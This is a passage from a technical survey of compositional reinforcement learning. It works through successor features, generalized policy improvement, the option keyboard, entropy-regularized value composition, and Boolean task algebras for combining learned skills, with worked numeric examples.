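The reward for any Boolean formula can be written as a weighted sum if each truth assignment has its own feature, which is 1 when exactly that combination of propositions is true and 0 otherwise. The weight is 1 for each assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for the rest. But n propositions have 2ⁿ assignments, so ten propositions need 1,024 features and twenty need more than a million.

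With one feature per proposition, ten propositions need only ten features, but most formulas no longer fit. Let w_c be the weight for "crate" and w_B the weight for "region B":

| True now | Weighted sum | Reward for "and" | Reward for "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate only | w_c | 0 | 1 |
| Region B only | w_B | 0 | 1 |
| Both | w_c + w_B | 1 | 1 |

For "and", the middle rows force both weights to be 0, so the last row requires 0 = 1. For "or", they force both weights to be 1, so the last row requires 1 + 1 = 1. Adding a constant feature equal to 1 makes negation possible, since "no crate" is 1 minus the crate feature, but it doesn't help with "and" or "or". One can add a feature for a particular conjunction, such as "crate and region B", but covering every conjunction again takes 2ⁿ features.

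Some environments rule out certain combinations of propositions, which can make the reward for a logical task a weighted sum of features. In ZoneEnv, at most one colour proposition is true at a time, so "blue or green" is a weighted sum of the colour features. In the warehouse, only 16 of the 32 combinations of five propositions can occur.

When a reward doesn't fit, the usual approach is to use the closest weighted sum instead. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) justifies this in terms of average performance over tasks, but the substitution can still change what the robot is rewarded for in an individual logical task. If the four rows are equally common, the closest fit to "and" (with a constant feature) gives a reward of 0.75 for both, 0.25 for either one alone and −0.25 for neither. A robot could then collect reward indefinitely by carrying a crate around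 outside region B.

Tasks that depend on order, such as the running example, can't be expressed as weighted sums of features without memory. The features describe a single step, so any weighting gives the same reward for reaching blue before green as after it. An automaton can supply the memory by changing the weights as the task progresses.

Reuse also requires features, which researchers usually design by hand, according to *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (Carvalho, Filos and colleagues, 2023). Carvalho and colleagues trained agents in BabyAI to pick up one type of object at a time, then tested them on picking up some types while avoiding others. A standard successor-feature network did best with hand-designed features and much worse when it had to learn them from rewards. Their own network, which splits the features among separate modules, learned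 features that worked about as well as the hand-designed ones.

### Which policies should the agent store?

GPI is optimal for every weighting if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every possible weighting. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) prove this in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*. Such a set can be finite even though there are infinitely many weightings, because one policy is often optimal for a range of them.

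Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds the set one policy at a time. In the copper and tin example, let the two prices add up to 1:

1. SFOLS trains a policy for each extreme, (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the copper and tin policies.
2. It looks for corner weights, where the best stored policy changes. With these two policies, the only corner is (0.5, 0.5).
3. It trains a policy for that corner and finds the plan of going ahead twice, which is worth 0.675 at any prices that add up to 1.
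4. The new policy creates two new corners, at copper prices of 0.325 and 0.675. Training there finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops with three policies.

Checking only the corners is enough because the stored set's largest shortfall always occurs at one of them.

The proof assumes that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Alegre and colleagues say that this loses no generality, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. Such rescaling can make positive weights add up to 1, but it can't make a negative weight non-negative. "Avoid yellow" needs either a negative weight on yellow or an extra feature that is −1 in yellow zones.

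In a small grid world where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, GPI over only three policies recovered the entire coverage set. But the size of a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. This is a particular problem for logical tasks, where the number of features may already be exponential in the number of propositions.

### The option keyboard

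GPI uses the same weights in every state. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent change them while it acts. Each weighting combines the stored skills, much as a chord combines piano keys, and a second policy, the meta-policy, learns which weighting to use. Each skill also has an extra action that ends it, so the agent can stop once the skill has served its purpose.

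Changing the weights solves the problem at the junction. If the meta-policy plays (−0.7, −0.7) there, going left or right scores −0.7 and going ahead scores −0.57, so the robot goes ahead. In the hall, the meta-policy plays (0.7, 0.7) and the robot continues to the third store. The copper policy alone is enough for this. With the right chords, its successor features can also send the robot left or right, so this one stored policy can replace the three in the coverage set.

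Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) look for such small sets systematically in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. Their method, OKB, starts with one policy and trains a meta-policy that takes the state and the task's weights as input. It then checks whether any action would improve on the trained meta-policy. If so, no chord of the current policies can produce that action, and OKB trains another policy and adds it to the set. The final set is never larger than a coverage set, and the keyboard is optimal for every weighting, provided training converges.

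OKB came close to optimal with two or three policies in Minecart, a standard test with three features. In a robot-arm task, its lead over SFOLS grew as the number of target locations rose from two to eight. Both methods had the same amount of training, and OKB used half of its training for the meta-policy.

The keyboard can also handle some rewards that are not weighted sums, provided that the optimal action in each state is also optimal for some weighting. The weighting can differ from state to state. Alegre and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other type. OKB learned the task, while an agent trained from scratch failed. This was not zero-shot, because the meta-policy trained on the new task. OKB could do without an automaton only because the agent could see which items were left.

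### More features or more policies?

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, divide current methods into direct ones, which learn a value function that takes the task as input, and compositional ones, which learn something else and compute the value from it. LTL2Action would count as direct, and successor features are compositional. They trace a method's total error to three sources:

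- reward error, when the method cannot represent the task's reward exactly
- inference error, when it cannot find the best policy for the task, as at the junction
- approximation error, when what it has learned is inaccurate

Successor features with GPI can have all three errors. Universal successor features replace the stored set with one network that takes the weights as input. This removes the inference error, but the network has to generalize to new weights. Forward-backward representations learn which states a policy will reach instead of predicting chosen features, so in theory they can represent any reward.

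Di Ventura and colleagues measured these errors in a grid world with 104 states. The features for the successor-feature methods divided the grid into blocks. Smaller blocks meant more features, and the reward error disappeared once every reward was a weighted sum of them. But with a fixed number of stored policies, GPI's inference error grew, because the same policies had to cover more possible weightings. The total error was similar for all the methods.

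Giving each truth assignment its own feature makes every Boolean reward exact, but it also adds weightings that the stored policies have to cover. A user who knows which formulas will come up can avoid many of these extra weightings by including features only for the conjunctions that those formulas need.

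## What does maximum-entropy learning make composable?

An ordinary policy usually settles on one way of doing its task. If a robot arm has to push a cylinder to any point on a line, it may learn to push it to the same point every time, which helps little if a later task also fixes the position along the line. Maximum-entropy learning also rewards the agent for varying its actions, which encourages it to learn many ways of doing the task. The resulting value functions satisfy equations that researchers can use to prove when stored skills can be combined exactly, and how large the error is otherwise.

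### Soft values and the temperature

The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

The entropy H is 0 for a policy that always picks the same action in a state and highest for one that picks uniformly at random. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth. The soft Q-function is the expected return with the later bonuses included, and its optimal version satisfies

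Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Ordinary Q-learning uses a maximum over actions instead of this log-sum-exp. The optimal maximum-entropy policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The table shows a state with two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.6.

| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | V(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.40 |
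| 0.1 | 88% | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.80 |

As α falls to zero, the log-sum-exp becomes the maximum, and the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Some researchers replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the reference policy is uniformly random, the two versions differ only by a constant per step.

### Todorov's linear equation

The first exact result, in Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), concerns a controller that chooses a probability distribution over next states rather than an action. Each step incurs a state cost q(x), plus a control cost that grows as the chosen distribution departs from the passive dynamics p, which describe how the system behaves without control. A task ends at a boundary state x with a final cost f(x).

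Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)) be the state's "desirability". Then

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ_x′ p(x′|x) z(x′)

This equation has no maximum in it and is linear, so a weighted sum of two solutions is also a solution. Suppose several tasks have the same dynamics, state costs and boundary states, and differ only in their final costs f_k. If a new task has the final cost

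f(x) = −log Σ_k w_k exp(−f_k(x))

then its desirability is exactly Σ_k w_k z_k(x) in every state, with no further learning.

The formula for f acts as a soft "or", because f is low wherever any of the f_k is low. For example, let f_1, the cost for "end in green", be 0 in green and 10 elsewhere, and let f_2, the cost for "end in blue", be 0 in blue and 10 elsewhere. With weights of ½, the combined cost f is 0.69 in either colour and 10 elsewhere.

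The new controller is a mixture of the old ones, and the share of controller k in state x is w_k z_k(x) / Σ_j w_j z_j(x). The mixture therefore gives more weight to the controller whose goal is easier to reach from x. Todorov tested this on a simulated human arm by mixing the controllers for two distant targets. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if pushed off course.

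The dynamics can be random here, but the controller must be free to reshape the probabilities of all possible next states. A robot with only a few actions usually can't do this. The method also requires knowing the passive dynamics in advance.

### An exact "or" for learned Q-functions

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, carried the result over to agents that choose ordinary actions and learn from experience. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

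- All tasks have the same states, actions and terminal states.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The rewards of the tasks differ only in the terminal states.
- Rewards are not discounted, and a policy that might never finish has an unboundedly low value, for instance because every step costs something.

Take non-negative weights w_k that add up to 1. If the new task's terminal reward is α log Σ_k w_k exp(r_k/α), its optimal soft Q-function is

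Q(s, a) = α log Σ_k w_k exp(Q_k(s, a)/α)

The proof is similar to Todorov's, because exp(Q/α) obeys a linear equation when the dynamics are deterministic.

The weights let a user favor one goal over another, but their influence fades as the temperature falls. The next table combines a value of 0.8 for "green" with a value of 0.6 for "blue".

| Temperature α | Equal weights | Weights of 0.1 for green and 0.9 for blue |
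|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Limit at 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the limit, the combined value is the maximum of the old tasks' optimal values, and this is the optimal value for the new task. GPI also takes a maximum, but it guarantees only a policy no worse than the stored policies.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested this in a grid game with six objects, using networks that took only images as input. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones, for 1.5 million steps each. An agent that acted on the maximum of the two networks' outputs took the shortest path to any purple or blue object.

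They also showed that the theorem fails when actions have random outcomes. Suppose the agent makes a single choice among three actions:

| Action | Chance of purple | Chance of blue | Larger stored value | True value of "purple or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The maximum selects a or b, although c always succeeds. Neither stored value contains the information that c never misses both colours.

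### Averaging as an approximate "and"

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that robots need "and" more than "or". A robot should reach its target and avoid the obstacle, and doing only one of these is of little use. They combine two skills by averaging their soft Q-functions:

Q_avg = ½(Q₁ + Q₂)

Averaging the soft Q-functions learned for r₁ and r₂ approximates the optimal soft Q-function for the average reward, ½(r₁ + r₂). The average reward is a weighted sum, so it in turn only approximates a logical "and".

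Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the average is never too low, and limit how much too high it can be. At α = 1,

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

where C satisfies

C(s, a) = γ E[ D(π₁(·|s′), π₂(·|s′)) + max over a′ of C(s′, a′) ]

D is the Rényi divergence of order ½, which measures disagreement between the two policies. It is 0 if they are identical and infinite if they never choose the same action. C therefore adds up future disagreement along the path where the policies disagree most. A second bound, built from C, limits how much reward the combined policy can lose. Both bounds are uninformative for deterministic policies, which have infinite divergence wherever they differ. Stochastic policies overlap more, which is the theoretical reason to learn skills with an entropy bonus.

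In the first test, the cylinder task, a simulated arm learned to push the cylinder to one of three vertical lines, one unit apart, or to a horizontal line. The researchers then averaged the Q-functions for a vertical line and the horizontal line to get the arm to push the cylinder to the point where the two lines cross. The table gives the cylinder's final distance from that point for soft Q-learning and for two methods without an entropy bonus, DDPG and NAF. "Direct" policies were trained on the combined task.

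| Target | Soft, direct | Soft, averaged | DDPG, direct | DDPG, averaged | NAF, direct | NAF, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

With soft Q-learning, averaging worked about as well as direct training and needed no new data from the environment, though the agent still had to train a network on old data to pick actions from the averaged values. But averaging worked about as well with DDPG, whose policies are deterministic and fall outside the guarantee. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that entropy makes skills easier to combine.

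In the second test, a real Sawyer robot arm learned to stack Lego blocks in under two hours, and separately learned to avoid an obstacle. The researchers then ran each policy, and a combination of the two, ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in three runs, while the combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked them in all ten. The avoidance policy had also received a reward for approaching the target block, so the two policies probably called for similar movements along much of the route.

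### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Averaging can fail badly when both skills favour an action for incompatible reasons. Suppose a robot at a junction can go right, to a store with 0.75 kilograms each of copper and tin, or left, to a fork. One branch of the fork leads to a store with 1 kilogram of copper, and the other to a store with 1 kilogram of tin. Entering any store ends the episode. We ignore discounting and, for now, entropy.

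| Move at the junction | Best value for copper | Best value for tin | Average | True value at prices of 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both skills favor left, so their average does too. But the copper value is based on the robot taking the copper branch, and the tin value is based on it taking the other one. The two policies agree at the junction and disagree one step later, so comparing them at the junction doesn't reveal the conflict.

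GPI gets this example right because left has a value of 0.5 under either stored policy. In the earlier copper and tin example, where the mixed store lies behind an empty hall, the robot collects only one metal under GPI. Averaging does even worse there. It sends the robot into the hall, which has a value of 0.81 from the junction under both skills, and then back out, because returning for a full kilogram has a higher value under both. At zero temperature the robot would go back and forth forever.

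### Divergence correction

Hunt and colleagues turn the error bound into an exact correction. For a task with reward b r₁ + (1 − b) r₂, where b is between 0 and 1, the optimal soft Q-function is

Q_b(s, a) = b Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s, a) − C_b(s, a)

and the correction satisfies

C_b(s, a) = −αγ E[ log Σ_a′ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/α) ]

When the policies favour different actions in the next state, the sum is small and the correction is large. Through the exponential term, the correction at the current state also reflects disagreement in later states.

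At the junction, let α be 0.1 and b be ½. At the fork, each policy takes its own branch with more than 99.99% probability, so the sum is about 0.013 and the correction for left is −0.1 × log 0.013, or 0.43. The correction for right is 0 because the episode ends there. The value of left falls from 1 to 0.57, with 0.5 from the metal and 0.07 from the entropy bonus at the fork. The robot's probability of going right rises from 8% to 86%.

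The agent has to learn an additional function C_b of the state, the action and b for every pair of skills, so ten skills require 45 of these functions. It can learn them before the new task arrives, from the same experience that trained the skills, by drawing a random b for each update. Unlike successor features, the method doesn't require the agent to observe every task's reward during training. Combining more than two skills requires a correction that depends on all the weights, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that GPI may be more practical in that case.

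They first compared the methods on an 8 × 8 grid with known values:

| Combined tasks | Averaging | GPI | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right, which conflict | Poor | Good | Good |
| Left and up, which are compatible | Good | Inconsistent | Good |
| Two full single rewards, or 0.75 of both elsewhere | Poor | Poor | Good |

They then built the last kind of task for a moving point, a robot arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". The corrected agents mostly found the compromise with all four bodies, while averaging did poorly. The corrected agents clearly outperformed GPI only with the point and the arm. A network that took b as a direct input matched the correction on the point but did not learn a good policy for the ant. These tasks were designed to expose the weakness of the older methods, and each result comes from only three to five training runs.

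A version that needs less computation learns only C_½ and estimates C_b for other values of b as 4b(1 − b) C_½. It performed almost as well, except on the moving-point task, where it also needed GPI's values as a lower bound.

### Bounds for other combinations

The correction covers only weighted averages of rewards. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to arbitrary ways of combining rewards by deriving an exact relation between the soft values of any two tasks with different rewards. The agent still has to learn the correction.

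Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, ask what the stored values imply without it. Their results allow random dynamics and rewards in any state, and hold for both soft and ordinary values:

| Combination | Reward at each step | Known without further learning |
|---|---|---|
| Or | max of r_k | Q ≥ max of Q_k |
| And | min of r_k | Q ≤ min of Q_k |
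| Not | −r₁ | Q ≥ −Q₁ |
| Weighted average | Σ w_k r_k | Q ≤ Σ w_k Q_k |

Each combination also has a bound on the other side, but computing it means learning another value function or accepting a cruder limit.

A valid bound can still rank the actions wrongly. In the three-action example, the "or" bounds of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 are all below the true values, yet the best action has the lowest bound. For "and", the upper bound for going left at the fork is 1, but the true value is 0 because no branch holds both metals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues obtain exact "and" and "not" by restricting the tasks and storing more than an ordinary Q-function.

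The bounds may be more useful for speeding up training on the new task. Adamczyk and colleagues trained an agent on an "or" task in a small maze and corrected its estimates whenever they fell below the bound. This helped the agent learn faster, although either stored skill would already have solved the task.

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, obtain bounds on both sides from any estimate Q, however someone arrived at it. They measure how far the estimate is from being consistent over one step of the new task:

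Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − Q(s, a)

Here V is computed from Q. The true value then lies between

r(s, a) + γ( E[V(s′)] + min Δ/(1 − γ) ) and r(s, a) + γ( E[V(s′)] + max Δ/(1 − γ) )

with the minimum and maximum taken over all states and actions. This exposes the mistake at the junction. For ordinary values and γ just below 1, the averaged estimate has a Δ of about −0.5 for going left and 0 for every other move. The upper bound for left is therefore about 0.5, below the 0.75 available on the right.

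The bounds are less informative when the errors are spread out and γ is high. If Δ ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, the gap between the bounds is 0.31 at LetterWorld's γ of 0.94, but about 10 at ZoneEnv's γ of 0.998, where completing a task earns a reward of 1. In large environments the agent can't check every state, so Adamczyk and colleagues use the smallest and largest Δ in a batch of recorded steps. The resulting bounds can be wrong if the batch misses the most extreme errors.

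## When can value functions be combined with and, or and not?

When outcomes are certain and tasks differ only in their final rewards, the larger of two stored values is the exact value of "or". Using the smaller value for "and" can send a robot the wrong way, even if both stored values are perfect. Exact versions of "and" and "not" require a value function that also records how to reach goals the robot would normally ignore.

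### Why the smaller value fails for "and"

Suppose a robot has to collect one object, and the episode ends when it reaches any object. A fork lies one step to the left of the start. A blue circle is one step from the fork on one side, and a beige square is one step from it on the other. A blue square is six steps to the right of the start. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. The final reward is 2 for an object that fits the task and −0.1 for any other.

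The robot has learned Q-functions for "blue" and for "square". Its new task is "blue and square", which only the blue square fits.

| First move | Q for "blue" | Q for "square" | Smaller value | True value for "blue and square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Right | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

A robot that follows the smaller of the two values goes left. At the fork, each object fits only one of the two tasks, so the smaller value is −0.2 for both objects. Going back has a value of 1.7 under both tasks, so the robot turns round. It then goes left again and repeats this forever.

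The blue square does not affect either Q-function at the start. Even the 1.6 for going right is the value of stepping right once and then returning to an object on the left. An ordinary Q-function keeps only the value of the best goal, and here each task has a different best goal.

Averaging the two Q-functions leads to the same loop. Training on the average of the two rewards would work in this layout, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that it wrongly rewards goals that fit only one task. The blue circle would earn a final reward of 0.95, so the robot would go there instead of to the blue square if the square were 13 or more steps away.

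### Extended value functions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues add a goal g to the inputs of the reward and the Q-function. The extended reward is

r̄(s, g, a) = r̄_min if s is a goal other than g, and r(s, a) otherwise

The extended Q-function Q̄(s, g, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then heading for g. The penalty r̄_min must be low enough that a robot heading for g never does better by ending somewhere else. Any value at or below (r_min − r_max) × D is low enough, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards and D is the longest trip the robot might need between two places. In the example, D is 7 steps, so the penalty is −2.1 × 7 = −14.7.

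Each cell of the next table gives the value of going left, then the value of going right.

| Object to head for | Q̄ for "blue" | Q̄ for "square" | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 1.8, 1.6 | −0.3, −0.5 | −0.3, −0.5 |
| Blue square | 1.2, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.4 |
| Beige square | −0.3, −0.5 | 1.8, 1.6 | −0.3, −0.5 |

The robot takes the smaller value in each row, then finds the highest of those values. The highest is 1.4, for going right to the blue square, which is correct.

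"And" requires taking the minimum over tasks before the maximum over goals. An ordinary Q-function has already taken the maximum over goals, so taking the minimum of several ordinary Q-functions does not give the exact result in general. For "or", both operations are maxima and their order doesn't matter, which is why van Niekerk and colleagues could combine ordinary Q-functions exactly. The last step, choosing the action with the highest value over all goals, is generalized policy improvement with one stored policy per goal.

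### The Boolean task algebra

The algebra depends on the same assumptions as van Niekerk and colleagues' exact "or" composition, including deterministic dynamics, no discounting, and rewards that differ between tasks only at a shared set of goal states.

Two special tasks serve as the limits. The universal task U gives every goal the highest final reward, and the empty task ∅ gives every goal the lowest. The operations on tasks and on extended value functions then have the same form:

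| New task | Final reward | Extended value function |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ or M₂ | max(r₁, r₂) | max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂) |
| M₁ and M₂ | min(r₁, r₂) | min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂) |
| not M | r_U + r_∅ − r | Q̄_U + Q̄_∅ − Q̄ |

"Not" swaps high and low values by subtracting each value from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values. For "not blue" and a first move left, the blue circle gets 1.8 − 0.3 − 1.8 = −0.3 and the beige square gets 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.8, so the robot goes left to the beige square.

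The central theorem is that these combinations are exact. Combining the tasks and then finding the optimal extended value function gives the same result as finding each task's optimal extended value function and then combining those. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism.

The proof depends on splitting the value into a journey and a destination. The penalty ensures that a robot heading for g does reach g. The step costs and dynamics are the same in every task, so the best route to g is also the same. Let G(s, g, a) be the reward collected on the way. Then

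Q̄(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r(g)

and only r(g), the final reward, depends on the task. For "or" this gives

max(G + r₁, G + r₂) = G + max(r₁, r₂)

"And" works the same way, with min. For "not", (G + r_U) + (G + r_∅) − (G + r) = G + (r_U + r_∅ − r).

The theorem holds for any final rewards, but the tasks obey all the laws of Boolean logic only if the final reward has just two possible values. Suppose the reward for an object under task M were 1, about halfway between 2 for fitting and −0.1 for not fitting. Its reward under "not M" would be 2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.9, so its reward under "M and not M" would also be 0.9, although a contradiction should give every object −0.1.

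*Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025), a later paper by the same team, covers graded rewards by using lattices, structures that need not satisfy every Boolean law. It still assumes deterministic dynamics and equal rewards away from the goals.

### How many tasks does the agent have to learn?

The first experiments use Four Rooms, a grid with a goal in the centre of each room. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and it ends the episode by choosing to stay on a goal. It receives a reward of -0.1 for each step and 2 for ending on the correct goal.

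Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained the agent on two base tasks, "reach a top room" and "reach a left room". They used a variant of Q-learning that keeps a list of the goals found so far and updates the value for each after every step. The two tasks distinguish all four rooms. For example, the top-right room is "top and not left". Any set of rooms can be described by joining such descriptions with "or", so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. One of them is "neither top nor left", which leads to the bottom-right room, a goal of neither base task.

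K base tasks can distinguish up to 2^K goals, so the number of base tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of goals. With that many goals, the base tasks can be combined into 2^(2^K) tasks, compared with only 2^K − 1 using "or" alone. In a version of Four Rooms with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their method needed 7 base tasks, compared with 40 for "or" alone, although their formula gives 6. These counts exclude the universal and empty tasks, which negation also requires. An extended value function also takes more experience to learn than an ordinary one, by a constant factor.

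The second environment is van Niekerk and colleagues' image-based grid game, whose six objects are squares and circles in blue, beige and purple. A network takes an image of the game and an image of the goal as inputs. After training on the tasks "blue" and "square", the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, or objects that were exactly one of the two, without further training.

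Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method when its assumptions fail. In Four Rooms, they added rewards for getting close to a goal, let tasks end at different goals, and made the agent sometimes slip in a random direction. Most of the 16 combined policies stayed optimal or nearly optimal. With image inputs, the method also worked when objects changed position in every episode and the agent collected an object just by touching it. The paper's reviewers still found the assumptions restrictive, and several wanted harder tests with neural networks.

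### Two value functions are enough

One reviewer wrote in 2020 that combining tasks in this way amounts to choosing subsets of the goal states. In June 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof turned this observation into a theorem and a simpler method.

A slice is the part of an extended value function that belongs to a single goal. It has the form G + r(g), where G is the same for every task. If there are only two possible final rewards, each goal has only two possible slices. Every optimal extended value function therefore takes its slices from two functions, using the universal task's for goals that fit the task and the empty task's for all other goals.

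The next table shows this for the robot, again with the value of going left first.

| Object to head for | Universal task | Empty task | Slice for "blue and square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 1.8, 1.6 | −0.3, −0.5 | empty |
| Blue square | 1.2, 1.4 | −0.9, −0.7 | universal |
| Beige square | 1.8, 1.6 | −0.3, −0.5 | empty |

The program can now apply the logic to sets of goals before it uses any values. "Or" is the union of two sets, "and" is their intersection, and "not" is everything outside a set. For "blue and square", the program intersects {blue circle, blue square} with {blue square, beige square}, gets {blue square}, and copies the matching slices.

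Any two base tasks are enough if each goal fits exactly one of them, such as "blue" and "not blue", because together they contain both slices for every goal. A logarithmic set of base tasks is therefore unnecessary. A 2022 paper by the team behind the original algebra had already noted that the slices reduce to two kinds, and skill machines, which extend the algebra to ordered tasks, train only two value functions.

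Given the theorem, the original algebra seems less powerful than the number of combinations suggests. The agent learns only how to reach each goal separately. The logical expression then determines which goals count, and the agent takes a route it already knew to one of them. An agent that has learned to reach 40 goals can do about a trillion tasks, but only because 40 goals have that many subsets, and the same is true of an agent with a map and a list of acceptable destinations.

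The proof suggests that one function would be enough. The universal and empty values in the table differ everywhere by 2.1, the gap between the two final rewards, so a program could calculate either from the other. With graded rewards, a slice for a reachable goal would likewise be the universal slice shifted by a constant. In practice, two separately trained networks will have different errors, so the difference will not be exactly constant.

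An optimal policy for the combined reward may not carry out the task. If the blue square were 24 steps away, reaching it would be worth −0.4, and the robot would do better to end the episode at the blue circle for −0.3. A higher final reward would prevent this. For an impossible task such as "blue and beige", the robot goes to the nearest object. With goal sets, a program can detect that the task is impossible before the robot moves, because the intersection of the sets is empty.

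Learning to reach every goal still takes a lot of training. *Learning World Value Functions with Successor Representation and Vision Models* (Frasco, Jarvis and Nangue Tasse, 2026) describes an agent that needs less training because it learns one model of how it moves through an environment and a separate reward map for each goal. A vision network predicts where the rewards are, so the agent can assemble the value functions instead of learning each one by trial and error. In two-dimensional navigation tasks, this agent performed as well as one with ideal information.

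### Do extra base tasks help in practice?

Two value functions are enough when they are perfect, but extra ones might still help while the agent is learning. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof therefore compared their goal-set method with the original at many stages of training.

In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, the goal-set method earned higher returns early on, even though the original method used more training in total because every value function had the same training budget. Both methods became optimal with enough training. The researchers suspect that max and min mix the errors of partly trained value functions. A minimum may then take some values from one function and some from the other, whereas the goal-set method always copies an entire slice.

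The results were mixed in the image-based game. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof trained four networks, for the universal task, the empty task, "blue" and "square", and tested them on five tasks. The original method used all four networks, and the goal-set method used only the first two. Both reached a similar final return, but the original method needed fewer training steps per network. This was true on all five tasks, including the three that no network was trained on, so training on the test tasks doesn't explain the difference. The goal-set method did better when training was counted across all the networks.

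The better method therefore depends on whether time or computation is scarcer. If the networks can train in parallel, the original method may be ready sooner, but it uses about twice as much computation. The comparison is based on three training runs and very simple tasks.

The researchers built ordered tasks out of the combinations in two further environments, an office grid and a simulated robot with continuous control. Extra base tasks did not help there either. Combining value functions was faster with goal sets in every environment where they measured it, because the program only copies slices.

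### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

The proof fails when outcomes are random because a robot can no longer be sure of reaching the goal it heads for. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and the robot makes a single choice among three actions. Reaching a goal that fits the task earns a reward of 1, and reaching any other goal earns 0.

| Action | Outcome | Cost | Value for "A" | Value for "B" | Value for "A or B" |
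|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | B for certain | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | A or B, with equal chances | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Each task has a different best action. For "A or B" it is c, because reaching either goal completes the task. An extended value function can't represent this, because with A as the goal, c ends at the wrong place half the time and incurs the penalty. Even with a penalty of only −1.5, the extended value of c is 0.5 − 0.75 − 0.125 = −0.375. A robot following the combined function therefore chooses a or b and earns 0.5 instead of 0.875.

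Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof extend this to n goals. Their environment has one action for each non-empty set of goals. The action for a set T leads to a random member of T and costs 0.5/|T|², where |T| is the number of goals in the set. Now take a task with the goal set W:

- The action for W always succeeds.
- An action for a larger set that contains W costs less but sometimes ends at a goal outside W, which loses more than it saves.
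- An action for a smaller set inside W also always succeeds but costs more.
- An action for a set that only partly overlaps W does worse than one for a set of the same size that contains more of W.

The best action is therefore different for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 goal sets, or 65,535 sets with 16 goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that a method that takes a maximum or a weighted average over the Q-functions of a small set of stored policies cannot always be optimal.

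This is a worst case, and it requires an environment with as many actions as there are goal sets. A robot with ten actions could not face this exact choice in any one state. Randomness also does less harm if it affects how the agent reaches a goal but not which goal it ends in. In the room grids, a slip delays the agent, but the episode still ends only when the agent chooses to stay, and that action never slips.

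Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested such slips in their grids, retraining all the value functions for each slip probability. Both methods stayed close to optimal at low probabilities but fell short at high ones, the original method by more. The next table shows how much higher the average return was with goal sets than with the original method in the 16-goal grid, grouped by how much negation the original method's formula contained.

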